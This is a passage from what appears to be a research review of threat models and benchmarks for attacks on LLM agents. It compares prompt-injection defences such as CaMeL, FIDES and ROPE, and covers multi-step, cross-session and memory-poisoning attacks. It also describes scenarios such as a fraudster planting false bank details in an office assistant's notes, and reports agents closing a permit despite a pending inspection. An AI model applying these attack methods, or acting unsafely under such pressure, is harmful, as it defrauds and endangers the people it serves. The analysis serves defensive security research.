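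AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents have to change their plans as they go, better shows how much these defenses reduce task completion. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3% and ordinary task completion from 46.7% to 36.7%. CaMeL, which uses fixed plans, completed no tasks. The setup may explain some of that failure, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL works well only if the tool descriptions specify the format of every result.

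ROPE's usefulness also depends on the router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and attack success rose to 5.8% when they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash. Forbidding the router to loosen the default rules brought attack success back to zero, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed at most 18.3% of its tasks.

### A malicious user

All three designs trust the user, so when the attacker is the user, every request gets the label T and passes the checks. The designs would not stop a user who has an agent compress a patent application and then delete both copies, or one who builds a security hole from three ordinary work tickets.

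Kolluri and colleagues reply that jailbreaks and direct injections are outside their threat model. A defence doesn't have to stop every attack, and few other defences can guarantee protection against the attacks they cover. But a firm that lets the public use its agent can't base its whole threat model on this view.

### Work that depends on untrusted data

Legitimate tasks often need the data that the checks exclude. In *AutoDojo*, Ma and colleagues sort tasks by whether the user specifies everything, leaves a detail such as the amount to a document, or leaves the action itself open, as in "do all the tasks on my list". With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of task. In AgentDyn, 38 of the 60 tasks leave a detail or the action open.

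In AgentDyn, one user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE blocks the payment even though the bill is genuine. It would also block payment of an honest first invoice from a new supplier. In runs without attacks, ROPE blocked at least one action in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of those failed for this reason.

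When a task needs nothing from untrusted text, the protection can add almost no burden. Prudentia stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, without asking for any approvals, but the user's tasks were only to comment on a post or vote for it. For harder tasks, the designers propose asking the user, extracting a single yes or no, or getting platforms to authenticate more of what agents read. A verified signature from the electricity company would solve the problem of the bill. Until such signatures are common, someone has to check the first payment to a new account, as careful firms already do.

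### False facts and harmful messages

Labels work well against false values, because an account number from an untrusted source is labelled untrusted whether or not the text around it contains instructions. They are less effective against a false fact that leads the agent to misuse genuine values. In the refund attack by Liu and colleagues, a false message leads the agent to repeat a refund whose details all match genuine records.

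ROPE could allow that refund if its rules accept those records. CaMeL could also allow it if the plan includes a step for repeating failed refunds, because the false message would only determine whether that step runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the plan. FIDES would stop the refund if the planner had read the whole message, but the refund could go through if the planner had received only a yes or no and the policy accepted such answers. One wrong bit would be enough to pay the refund twice, even though Costa and colleagues are right that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

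An agent can also cause harm just through what it writes. Across all its tests with fixed attacks, ROPE let 51 attacks through. In 23 of these, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let text that an attacker could write fully determine a sensitive value. The phishing attack on Bunq's assistant was like the first group, because the assistant delivered it in an answer to the customer.

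More checks would help only if the firm knew which ones to add. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failures of injection defences to six causes, including policies that don't cover every case and loose control over the values passed to tools. Even if a system is guaranteed to enforce its policies, it won't stop an attack that they allow.

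Ma and colleagues reply that ROPE still limits the damage. For inputs with an origin rule, the attacker can steer the agent only towards values from trusted sources, not to an account of their choosing. This does constrain an outsider, but the limit is much weaker when the attacker is already in the firm's records, for example as the customer who gets the second refund.

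## What the attacker is assumed to control and know

Supporters of the four views often disagree because they have different attackers in mind. CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE treat the user as trusted and defend against strangers who plant text. Much of the best evidence for the sequence view concerns malicious users who ask for one harmless-looking thing at a time. The campaign view mostly concerns strangers whose text remains after they leave. A defence can therefore stop every attack in one test and none in another without either result being wrong.

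Some disagreements remain even when the attacker is the same. A firm facing a particular invoice fraudster must still choose whether to train the assistant to question new account numbers, review the whole run, or check where each number came from. Published results can help with that choice only if the researchers assumed roughly the same attacker.

### Five published threat models

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark with 22 attack families, each with its own assumptions about the attacker. The table compares it with STAC, AgentLAB, the staged injections and ShadowMem, Wang and colleagues' defence built around a separate security memory.

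| | STAC (Li and colleagues) | AgentLAB (Jiang and colleagues) | ShadowMem (Wang and colleagues) | Staged injection (Liu and colleagues) | BLINDSPOT (Asif and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | User | User or environment | User or environment | Environment | Depends on the attack |
| Access | Writes prompts; may supply a false history | Writes prompts, or content the agent reads | Writes prompts, or content the agent reads | Plants content in one of six places, such as skills, memory or files | Depends on the attack |
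| Knowledge | The tools, data and starting state, but not the model's weights or system prompt | The agent's actions and responses, and sometimes its reasoning | The whole trajectory, but not the model's parameters or the defence | The task, likely tools and main steps | Depends on the attack; can include the dialogue and the state of the environment |
| Adapts during the run | Yes, for up to three turns | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the attacker is the user |
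| Goal | A harmful final tool call | A malicious task | A malicious tool call | A specific outcome that the user didn't authorise | An action or state that the scenario's policy forbids |
| Exclusions | Indirect injection; changes to tools or the system prompt | None listed | Memory poisoning, goal drifting, and harm without a tool call | One-stage attacks; attacks on the program that checks the agent | Attacks that a scenario lacks the tools or conditions for |

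Researchers use the same labels for attackers with different knowledge. Li and colleagues call STAC's attacker "white-box" because it knows the environment, although it can't see inside the model. Jiang and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who can read the agent's reasoning. In ShadowMem, a "grey-box" attacker sees the trajectory but not the model's parameters or the defence.

The five attackers also can't be ranked from weak to strong. ShadowMem's attacker sees everything in the run, including an innocent user's instructions, while the invoice fraudster sees none of it. But ShadowMem's attacker knows nothing about the defence, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting their attacks to each one. Tests with ShadowMem's attacker could therefore overstate the danger from an ordinary fraudster and understate the danger from someone who has studied ShadowMem.

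ShadowMem excludes memory poisoning and goal drifting, which correspond to two of AgentLAB's five attack types. All four people who created AgentLAB also worked on ShadowMem. Good results in ShadowMem's own tests are therefore no evidence that it would stop the false bank details from passing through the office assistant's notes.

### STAC's attacker with less knowledge

STAC assumes an attacker who knows which tools the agent has and what data the environment contains. Li and colleagues consider this realistic for an insider, a criminal who has taken over an account, or a security team testing its own agent. They accept that other attackers would generally know less.

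They also defend giving the agent a ready-made history in their test. An attacker could forge such a history by taking over an account, tampering with a session or using a program that accepts old message logs. But forging a conversation doesn't change any files. In the patent example, if the attacker only faked the record of the first two steps, the original document would still be on the disk, and deleting the ZIP files wouldn't destroy it. A false history can make an agent more willing to take the last step, but attacks like this one work only if the earlier steps actually happened.

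In Li and colleagues' small test on GPT-4.1 with real tools, the attacker saw only descriptions of the file and browser tools. Across 32 tasks, it succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could prepare a chain of tool calls and 12.5% when it had to improvise. In the comparable simulated test, where the attacker had full knowledge, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time.

The tasks and tools changed along with the attacker's knowledge, so the gap between 95.1% and 35.5% doesn't measure the effect of knowledge alone. The counts are also small, at about 11 successes with preparation and four without. Li and colleagues describe the real-tool result as an approximate lower bound for an outside attacker, but that attacker could build its chains and check them on the live tools before approaching the agent. An outsider who can't do this would probably succeed less often.

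In another test, more knowledge made the attacker less successful. Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact text of the prompt defending GPT-4.1 and told it to get around the defence. Its success rate after three turns fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The attacker had openly tried to argue its way past the defence instead of letting the earlier steps lead naturally to the last one, and this gave the agent new reasons to refuse. A competent attacker could have ignored the extra information and attacked as before, so the test shows that this automated attacker used the information badly, but not that a defence is safe once attackers know about it.

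### Watching, rehearsing and leaving

In AgentLAB, an attacker in the environment can rewrite the planted text after seeing what the agent did. In practice, such an attacker would need to see the agent's actions and control something the agent will read later. Someone who runs a tool that the agent calls repeatedly might be able to do both, but a fraudster who emails an invoice can do neither.

Liu and colleagues let their attacker run the same task on the same kind of agent before the attack, see what goes wrong and revise the planted text. Once the real run begins, the attacker can't change the text or watch what happens. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) also lets the attacker learn from earlier attempts, but doesn't let it see the model's internals, private instructions or safety rules.

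An attacker can easily rehearse against Codex or Claude Code, since anyone can get a copy. Rehearsing against the office assistant is harder because its notes and supplier list are private. Although the threat model of Liu and colleagues requires only that the attacker can reasonably infer the task and its main steps, the program that designed their attacks had the complete record of a normal run of the same task. Their attacks show what a well-prepared attacker can do, but a fraudster working from guesses might fail more often.

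*APEX-Harm* (2026), a benchmark for agents in shared workspaces, includes an attacker program that watches the shared folders and changes files while the agent works, but can't read the user's prompt or get into the user's accounts. The benchmark divides what attackers know and can do into five items, such as knowing three or four keywords from the user's request or being able to create files in a shared folder. This division is useful because a colleague might have access to the folder without knowing the request, and an outsider who guesses the request might not have access to the folder.

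At the other extreme, the attacker in *After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plants text once and then has no further contact with the system, so the agent itself has to keep the attack going. The attacker in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* similarly plants one or two documents and cannot observe the runs. These assumptions fit the invoice fraudster much better than the assumption that an attacker can respond to every step.

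### Two formal definitions

An early formal definition comes from Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. The attacker has a set of models M and a test r, which gives 1 for an output that the attacker wants and 0 for any other. At turn n, the attacker looks at the transcript τ of all earlier models, prompts and outputs, then chooses the next prompt x and model m:

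a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The attacker wins if the output oₙ passes the test, so that r(oₙ) = 1, and fails after N unsuccessful rounds.

This definition makes two parts of a threat model precise: whether the attacker adapts using τ or ignores it and plans everything in advance, and how many attempts the attacker can make (N).

A threat model also needs to limit the attacker's own ability. An attacker who could write the malicious output alone could have any model copy it, and the model would have contributed nothing. Jones and colleagues mention that an attacker does need the models when the attack has to run automatically or when no person could produce the output. They mostly studied automated attacks. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus wrote secure code and a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, added a vulnerability. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded about 3% alone.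 Both models are now out of date, but the result showed early on that testing each model separately can miss an attack that uses several.

The definition fits chatbots better than agents because r evaluates one output at a time. It would cover the patent example only if r evaluated the whole transcript.

Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, a framework for automated attacks on agents, made the attacker's knowledge part of the attack. They define an attack as a trajectory

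(b₀, a₀, o₁, b₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ)

where b is what the attacker knows, a is the attacker's action (not the agent's) and o is what the attacker then observes. Each observation updates the attacker's knowledge:

bₜ₊₁ = update(bₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Under this definition, the attacker's knowledge can grow during an attack, whereas most threat models treat it as a starting condition. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker finds a customer's ID in one system and uses it in an attack on another. Saying that a fraudster doesn't know the firm's suppliers therefore describes only b₀, the attacker's knowledge at the start. If the assistant answers emails from strangers, a careless reply could reveal the suppliers, so the defender also has to consider what an attacker could learn during the attack.

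A successful search for the most harmful trajectory gives a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability, because the worst case is at least as bad as the attack found and could be worse. Lu and colleagues run such a search but incorrectly say that it approximates an upper bound.

### BLINDSPOT's six axes and dwell time

Asif and colleagues describe each family of attacks along six axes: where the attack comes from, which part of the agent it targets, how it works, how it unfolds over time, what harm it does and what the attacker knows. The false invoice comes from the environment, targets the assistant's memory and works through a planted claim. It takes effect after a delay, diverts a payment and requires the attacker to know a supplier's name.

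The user is a source of the attack in 13 of the 22 families, and only three families include attacks that work in one shot. The time axis distinguishes between attacks that unfold gradually, in stages, after a delay or across sessions. It also records whether the attacker adapts, which should be a separate axis because an attack can be both delayed and adaptive. In BLINDSPOT's tests, all 13 models failed more often when the attacker could react to their replies. No axis covers the attacker's budget.

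The axes also don't measure dwell time, which is how long an attack stays in place. In network security, the term usually means the time between a break-in and its discovery. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Towards Safe World Models* to attacks on systems that predict the results of their own actions, such as robots. For attacks that unfold over time, they record dwell time and whether the effect survives a memory refresh or a return to an earlier version. The same questions make sense for the office assistant. If the false account number stays in its notes for two months and the firm pays this supplier monthly, the fraudster gets two payments from one email.

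Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on dwell time. They used agents that reload a memory file in every session and can also wake up at set intervals to carry out tasks from a second file. With the default interval of 30 minutes, a malicious task in that file could run 48 times a day. After planting text, the researchers ran five later sessions and measured

trigger rate in session N = cases with harm in session N / cases in which the agent saved the text

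In the memory tests, GPT-5.4 saved the planted text in only three of 36 cases, but all three led to harm in every later session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in eight cases, and six or eight of those led to harm in each later session. Qwen3 saved it in 24 cases, and between 14 and 17 of those led to harm.

Xu and colleagues ran five sessions, each with a fresh agent, the same files and the same request, and concluded that planted text doesn't lose its effect over time. Under those conditions there was little reason for the result to change, yet the number of scheduled tasks that did harm with Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell from 17 to 15 of 30. The experiment shows that such an attack can last if nobody touches the files, but not how long it would last in an office where the assistant keeps revising its notes and people sometimes correct them.

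### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

A firm protecting an agent is more likely to start from a standard list than from a research paper. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common website security flaws, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025, which includes risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and groups them by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access to a system or keeping it. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

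Together, these frameworks help a firm list what could go wrong, what an attacker might do and what to ask about the attacker. For a particular agent, the firm still has to decide how many false invoices a fraudster could send, whether the fraudster could practise on a copy of the assistant, and whether a false note counts as a successful attack or only a payment does.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, criticises existing taxonomies for sorting threats by type without showing which part of the agent is vulnerable or how long the threat takes to appear. This criticism is a little unfair to ATLAS, which has a category for persistence, but that category alone doesn't distinguish an attack that lasts an hour from one that lasts a year. Chu proposes four classes of attack: those that take effect within one model call, those that take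 effect within one session, those that take effect across several sessions, and those that sit in the model's training or have no distinct planted text.

Chu reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and reported that no benchmark covered the last two classes. However, AgentLAB, published in February 2026, already included memory poisoning, and Xu and colleagues have since followed attacks through five later sessions. Benchmarks are therefore beginning to cover attacks across sessions, but neither of these two covers the fourth class.

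### A threat model for the office assistant

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, separates what attackers can access from what they know. Access makes an attack possible, while knowledge only makes it easier or more likely to work. For example, knowing a supplier's name is useless to a fraudster who can't get an invoice to the assistant. The paper also distinguishes the people who might attack, such as users, merchants and outsiders, from the components they might attack through.

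The firm could write its threat model using only fields from published work:

| Field | Taken from | The firm's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parts | Liu and colleagues | The user's orders, the tools, the permissions and the record of the run |
| Attacker | *Beyond the Mandate* | An outside fraudster |
| Access | *Beyond the Mandate* | Can email invoices; can't read the notes or use the tools |
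| Knowledge of the task | Liu and colleagues | Knows one supplier's name and that the assistant files invoices before paying them |
| Knowledge of the defence | Wang and colleagues | Knows how it works |
| Ability to adapt | Liu and colleagues | Can practise on a similar assistant; can't watch or change the real run |
| Attempts | Jones and colleagues | Five invoices |
| Goal | Liu and colleagues | A payment to the fraudster's account |
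| Persistence | *Towards Safe World Models* | False details can stay in the notes until someone corrects them |
| Exclusions | Wang and colleagues | Malicious employees; break-ins to a supplier's mailbox |

The firm's threat model follows ShadowMem in stating whether the attacker knows about the defence. Unlike ShadowMem, the firm assumes the attacker does, which is the safer assumption for a defender.

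No single published test matches this attacker. The staged injections come closest, since they use planted text that the attacker has rehearsed and can't change. But they cover a single run, and the fraud depends on a note that the assistant reads three days later. So the firm would also need something like the memory tests by Xu and colleagues, with invoices and payments in place of the original tasks.

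### How one change affects the choice of test

If the firm decides that an employee might be the attacker, it needs tests such as STAC or AgentLAB's tool chaining. ROPE's perfect score against task injection would not help the firm judge that risk.

Breaking into the supplier's real mailbox has a similar effect. The false invoice would come from a verified address, and ROPE can accept values from a verified sender that the user has named, so the attack could succeed without forging anything or defeating the check. As *Beyond the Mandate* puts it, an attacker who compromises a component gains that component's permissions. The firm would need a test in which the malicious content comes from a trusted source, and a rule such as phoning the supplier to confirm any new account.

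Perhaps the fraudster is a contractor who shares a folder with the firm. This attacker could see when the assistant opens a file and replace it at the right moment. A test with fixed invoices would not cover this attack, so the relevant test would be one like *APEX-Harm*, where files change while the agent is working.

The firm might also suspect that the notes already contain false details, perhaps from before it installed any defence. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) tests this situation by starting with an agent whose memory someone has already contaminated. The starting point can greatly change the result. In the memory tests by Xu and colleagues, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 8.3% of cases when the attacker still had to get the text saved. The success rate would have been 100% if the test had started from the saved text in those same cases. The first figure is relevant to a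 firm with clean notes, and the second to a firm deciding how urgently to check old ones.

The number of attempts can matter as much as any of these. Suppose each false invoice has an independent 2% chance of success. Five invoices would give the fraudster about a 10% chance of at least one payment, and a hundred would give about 87%. If the firm can't limit how many invoices a stranger sends, a test that tries each attack once will make the assistant look much safer than it is.

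## Whether spreading an attack over steps makes it stronger

The number of attempts also complicates the main dispute between the first two views. On the sequence view, spreading an attack over several steps makes it stronger because each step looks less suspicious. On the single-step view, every extra step gives the agent another chance to refuse. Both effects can occur in the same attack. Suppose a direct attack succeeds with probability p, and the attacker splits it into k steps, each of which succeeds with probability q if the earlier ones have. The split attack is stronger if

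qᵏ > p

If the direct attack works 2% of the time, a five-step version is stronger as long as each step works more than 46% of the time. If the direct attack works 82% of the time, each step has to work more than 96% of the time. Splitting an attack can therefore help most against an agent that usually refuses the direct attack.

### AgentLAB's one-shot comparison

Jiang and colleagues compared AgentLAB's task injections with a one-shot attack from AgentDojo. The task injections lead the agent to the attacker's task through a plausible extra action, while the one-shot attack plants a single message telling the agent to put the malicious task first.

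| Agent | One-shot attack | Multi-step attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | +11.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | +36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | +17.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | +19.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | +2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 144 cases. If there were 144, successful attacks rose from 3 to 31 on GPT-5.1 but only from 59 to 62 on Gemini 3, and the smaller rise could easily be chance. Claude resisted both attacks every time, so we can't tell from its results which attack is stronger.

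Jiang and colleagues conclude that diverting an agent gradually works better than a direct injection, but their two attacks differed in more than the number of steps. The one-shot attack used a fixed template. The multi-step attacker wrote new text for each case, saw the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and learned from its earlier successes. It also had up to five rounds per case and stopped at the first success.

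The extra rounds alone could explain the result for GPT-4o. If the five tries were independent, a 79.9% overall success rate would mean each try succeeded 27.4% of the time, less than half the one-shot attack's 62.5%. For GPT-5.1, the rate per try would be 4.7%, still more than double the one-shot rate. But the tries weren't independent. Some cases are harder than others, which would make the true rate per try higher, and the attacker learned between rounds, which would make its first try weaker than its last. The published figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

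GPT-5.1's tenfold rise may also partly reflect how Jiang and colleagues built the benchmark. They confirmed that each task was malicious by checking that GPT-5.1 consistently refused it. The model's one-shot rate was therefore likely to be low from the start, and more likely to rise than fall under any other attack.

A fixed template is also a poor guide to what a one-shot attack can do. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three standard templates for planted text on 12 models. Switching templates, without adding steps, raised the rate of unsafe outcomes for Qwen3.5-397B from 0.6% to 24.9%, a bigger change than GPT-5.1's in AgentLAB. AgentLAB used the kind of template that was strongest for ten of the 12 models, so Jiang and colleagues didn't pick an especially weak one, but they still compared a fixed attack with one that could improve.

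The comparison also covers only task injection. Splitting an attack over steps should help most in tool chaining, where each request looks harmless, but the table has no one-shot version of that attack to compare it with.

### Turn limits and rewriting

Jiang and colleagues also varied the attacker's maximum number of turns and, separately, the number of optimisation steps, in which the attacker rewrites its text to make it more effective. They tested intent hijacking and task injection on GPT-4o and Qwen-3. The success rate of task injection against GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, while against Qwen-3 it levelled off at about 90% by the third turn. More optimisation steps also helped, but more gradually, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the number of turns matters more.

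The first curve could hardly have gone down, because an attack that succeeds within three turns also succeeds within a limit of five, and an attacker with no turns can't do anything. Each extra turn also gives the attacker another message, another look at the agent's behaviour and another chance to succeed. For task injection, the limits on turns and on rounds of generating new text are both five, so the turn curve may partly reflect the number of attempts.

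A fair one-shot attacker would know from the start that it had only one message and would write the best one it could. Reading the curve at a limit of one turn wouldn't measure this, because the multi-step attacker planned to use an intermediate action and would be cut off before finishing its attack.

The two curves show that both persistence and rewriting help this attacker. They don't show which helps more, because a turn and an optimisation step don't take equal effort. The number of turns an attack needs also doesn't measure its strength. Successful attacks on Qwen-3 averaged 4.6 turns for intent hijacking and 8.5 for tool chaining, but in tool chaining the attacker has to ask for each action separately.

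Research on chatbots has the same difficulty. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that a five-turn jailbreak succeeded 86% of the time and a single-turn one 35%, and attributes the gain to an attacker that adapts to earlier replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may beat another because it has better prompts, better decisions about when to retry or change direction, or simply a larger search budget.

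### The same scenarios with four and ten turns

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) held more factors constant in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. In their benchmark, a language model plays someone who pressures an agent, adapting each message to the agent's last action. In one scenario, the agent handles a building permit whose summary wrongly lists all inspections as complete. The agent checks the records and finds that the fire inspection is still pending. After two more messages urging it to keep things moving, it closes the permit anyway.

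The main tests allowed four turns. The researchers then ran 180 scenarios under both a four-turn and a ten-turn limit, keeping the agent's model, instructions, attacker settings and scoring the same within each pair. They used five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Scenarios | Pairs | Unsafe with four turns | Unsafe with ten turns | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) | 0.031 |
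| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) | 1.000 |
| The other 14 categories | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) | Not given |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) | 0.035 |

Long-horizon instability means that small errors and gaps in memory build up into a larger failure. The p-value of 0.031 is possible only if six of these scenarios went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. For the full set, the p-value implies that 17 scenarios became unsafe and six became safe. Outside the long-horizon category, then, 11 became unsafe and six became safe, a difference that chance would produce about a third of the time.

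So the only evidence for an effect comes from six scenarios in one category. Jia and colleagues predicted a rise there, which makes it more credible than a pattern found afterwards, but they also predicted one for objective drift and found none. The scoring adds some doubt, since individual human reviewers agreed with the automated judge 78.1% of the time.

Even if the rise is real, the extra messages could explain it, because the attacker sent up to six more in the longer runs. The test shows what happens when an attacker keeps trying, which is useful to a firm deciding how long a conversation to allow. Testing whether spreading an attack makes it stronger would require dividing the same amount of pressure among more turns.

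Jia and colleagues also examined 170 unsafe runs and found that the first unsafe behaviour came within the first two turns in 54.7% of them. They take this to mean that many failures occur before any extended interaction. But runs were limited to four turns, so about half of the failures would fall in the first two even if they were evenly spread.

### Attacks across sessions in AgentCanary

AgentCanary compares direct requests with attacks that run across several sessions. The user is the attacker in both. The direct set has 46 tasks. In a second version of this set, an attacker model rewrites each request in response to what the agent did. The cross-session set has 77 attacks that first plant something lasting, such as a false memory or a malicious skill, and later activate it with an innocent-looking request. Experts wrote 31 of these attacks, and an attack program generated the other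 46 from the direct tasks.

All 12 models ran in OpenClaw, with working tools inside isolated containers. The table gives the share of tasks with an unsafe outcome.

| Model | Direct request | Rewritten request | Across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 19.6% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.7% | 39.1% | 27.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6% | 19.6% | 41.6% |
| GLM-5 | 30.4% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
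| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28.3% | 54.3% | 49.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 45.7% | 45.7% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.9% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39.1% | 52.2% | 61.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 45.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.3% | 43.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 43.5% | 41.3% | 67.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.0% | 67.4% | 74.0% |

The averages are 35%, 42% and 51%. Cross-session attacks succeeded more often than direct requests against every model except Claude Opus 4.6, and more often than rewritten requests against ten of the 12. This is better evidence for the sequence view than AgentLAB's comparison, because the rewritten requests also came from an adaptive attacker. But for Opus and GPT-5.4, the differences between direct and cross-session attacks are small enough to be due to chance.

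Li and colleagues attribute the results to agents being unable to connect warning signs scattered across sessions. Their measure of whether the agent recognised the attack supports this for weaker models. Qwen3.5-122B recognised 52.2% of direct requests as attacks but only 22.1% of cross-session ones. But GPT-5.4 recognised about the same share of both, and Opus recognised more of the cross-session attacks (79.2%) than of the direct ones (69.6%).

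However, the two sets had different goals. The 46 generated attacks come from the direct tasks, so separate results for them would have given a nearly matched comparison. Li and colleagues instead combined them with the 31 attacks written by experts. If all 31 expert-written attacks worked, the generated attacks would have done no better than direct requests against ten of the 12 models. That is unlikely, but the published averages don't rule it out.

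AgentCanary's other results show how much the choice of tasks can matter. In a separate set of 104 tasks, the agent's memory already contains a malicious rule when the test begins, which should make the attack easier than having to plant the rule first. GPT-5.4 did have unsafe outcomes more often on these tasks than on the cross-session ones (38.5% compared with 27.3%), but Opus had them less often (3.8% compared with 24.7%). The two sets must therefore differ in more than whether the attacker has to plant something.

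Hiding an attack can also make it much stronger, even if it isn't spread over time. When Li and colleagues moved the malicious part of a skill from its readable description into its program files, the rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 13.7% to 76.5% for Qwen3.5-397B. Spreading an attack across sessions may also work by keeping the harmful part out of sight when the agent decides what to do. If so, the attack's strength depends more on what the agent can see at each step than on the number of steps.

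### Timed attacks on game-playing agents

The question of when to interfere is older than language-model agents. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied programs that had learned to play five Atari games from the images on the screen. The attacker made small changes to those images to lower the program's score. An earlier attack had altered every frame. Lin and colleagues instead limited how many frames the attacker could alter:

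b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

Here bₜ is 1 if the attacker alters frame t and 0 if not, L is the length of the game and Γ is the limit. The attacker acted only when the program rated one move much higher than another, as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. This did as much damage as altering every frame, but altered only a quarter as many. A second attack altered a series of frames to steer the program into a chosen situation, and succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games.

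The first result suggests that a few well-timed interventions can be as effective as many, and the second that a planned sequence can achieve a specific goal. Neither result applies directly to language models, because an altered frame soon leaves the screen, whereas planted text can stay in an agent's prompt for the rest of the run and affect many later steps.

### The comparison that would settle it

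Lin and colleagues did give the attacker an explicit budget, which most later comparisons lack. Let S(k, B) be the attack success rate when the attacker may spread an attack over as many as k messages or planted texts and has B opportunities to see how the agent responds. The effect of spreading is then

S(k, B) − S(1, B)

A fair comparison gives the split and direct attackers the same goal, knowledge, freedom to adapt and B. With B = 5, for example, one attacker could hold a five-message conversation, while the other could try five versions of a single message, each in a fresh run. Both would see five responses, but only the first attacker could build on what the agent had already agreed to. Both should also have equal time to find their best approach, since a strong split attack would beat a badly written direct one.

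Some harm takes several actions no matter how the attacker asks for it. A fair test of the ZIP example would let the agent take all three actions in both versions and change only whether the user requests them together or one at a time.

*Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a study of jailbreaks on chatbots, comes close to this design. Its multi-turn attackers get one conversation of up to five turns. One of its single-turn attackers gets up to five queries and can learn from each reply, but each query starts a new conversation. But the attackers are different programs, so one may succeed more often because it writes better messages.

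*David vs. Goliath* (2026) has the closest published test for agents, using reinforcement learning to train one agent to jailbreak another, once with a single turn and once with up to three. On the hardest tasks, the best success rates during training were 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with three. The single-turn attacker was allowed more text but wrote similarly short messages. When both attackers could learn, extra turns lost most of their advantage. But three turns is a short attack, and the single-turn attacker found direct requests that worked, so the result may not apply to goals that an agent refuses however the attacker words them.

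STAC and MOSAIC-Bench both suggest that splitting an attack into steps can help a malicious user. In each, attacks succeeded more often in steps than as a direct request, although STAC supplied the earlier steps ready-made. As the inequality at the start of this section predicts, the gain was larger in MOSAIC-Bench, where direct requests seldom worked.

There is less reason to expect spreading to strengthen an attack when an outsider plants the text. In Hossain and Haldar's data, injections further from the sensitive action succeeded less often, though they compared different runs instead of deliberately varying the distance. A direct test would give two attackers the same places to plant text and the same number of practice runs, but require one to put all its text in a single place.

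Such a test would also need to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60%, researchers need nearly 400 cases for each version, or fewer if they pair the cases. ForesightSafety-SAGE had 35 pairs in its long-horizon category, and AgentCanary had 46 direct tasks.

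## How to tell whether an attack over many steps succeeded

A larger test helps only if the testers agree on which runs the attacker won. The success condition determines whether a failed payment to the fraudster counts as a win, but testers have to make several other choices before they can interpret a success rate.

### What testers have to decide in advance

Liu and colleagues set the attacker's goal before the agent starts and define it as an outcome instead of a list of actions. An attack can therefore succeed through unexpected actions, but testers can't choose a goal afterwards to match whatever went wrong.

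The limit on turns can change a result as much as the choice of model. In BLINDSPOT (Asif et al.), GPT-4o did something unsafe in 5% of attacks when the attacker had one turn, 11% with four, 17% with eight and 22% with no early cut-off. The limit can also distort comparisons between models. In STAC (Li et al.), the attack success rates for GPT-4.1 and Magistral Small were 87.4% and 46.2% after one turn, a gap of 41 percentage points, but 93.4% and 77.8% after three, a gap of 16. AgentLAB (Jiang et al.) sets a different limit for each attack type, from five turns for task injection to 20 for tool chaining, so its overall averages mix short attacks with long ones.

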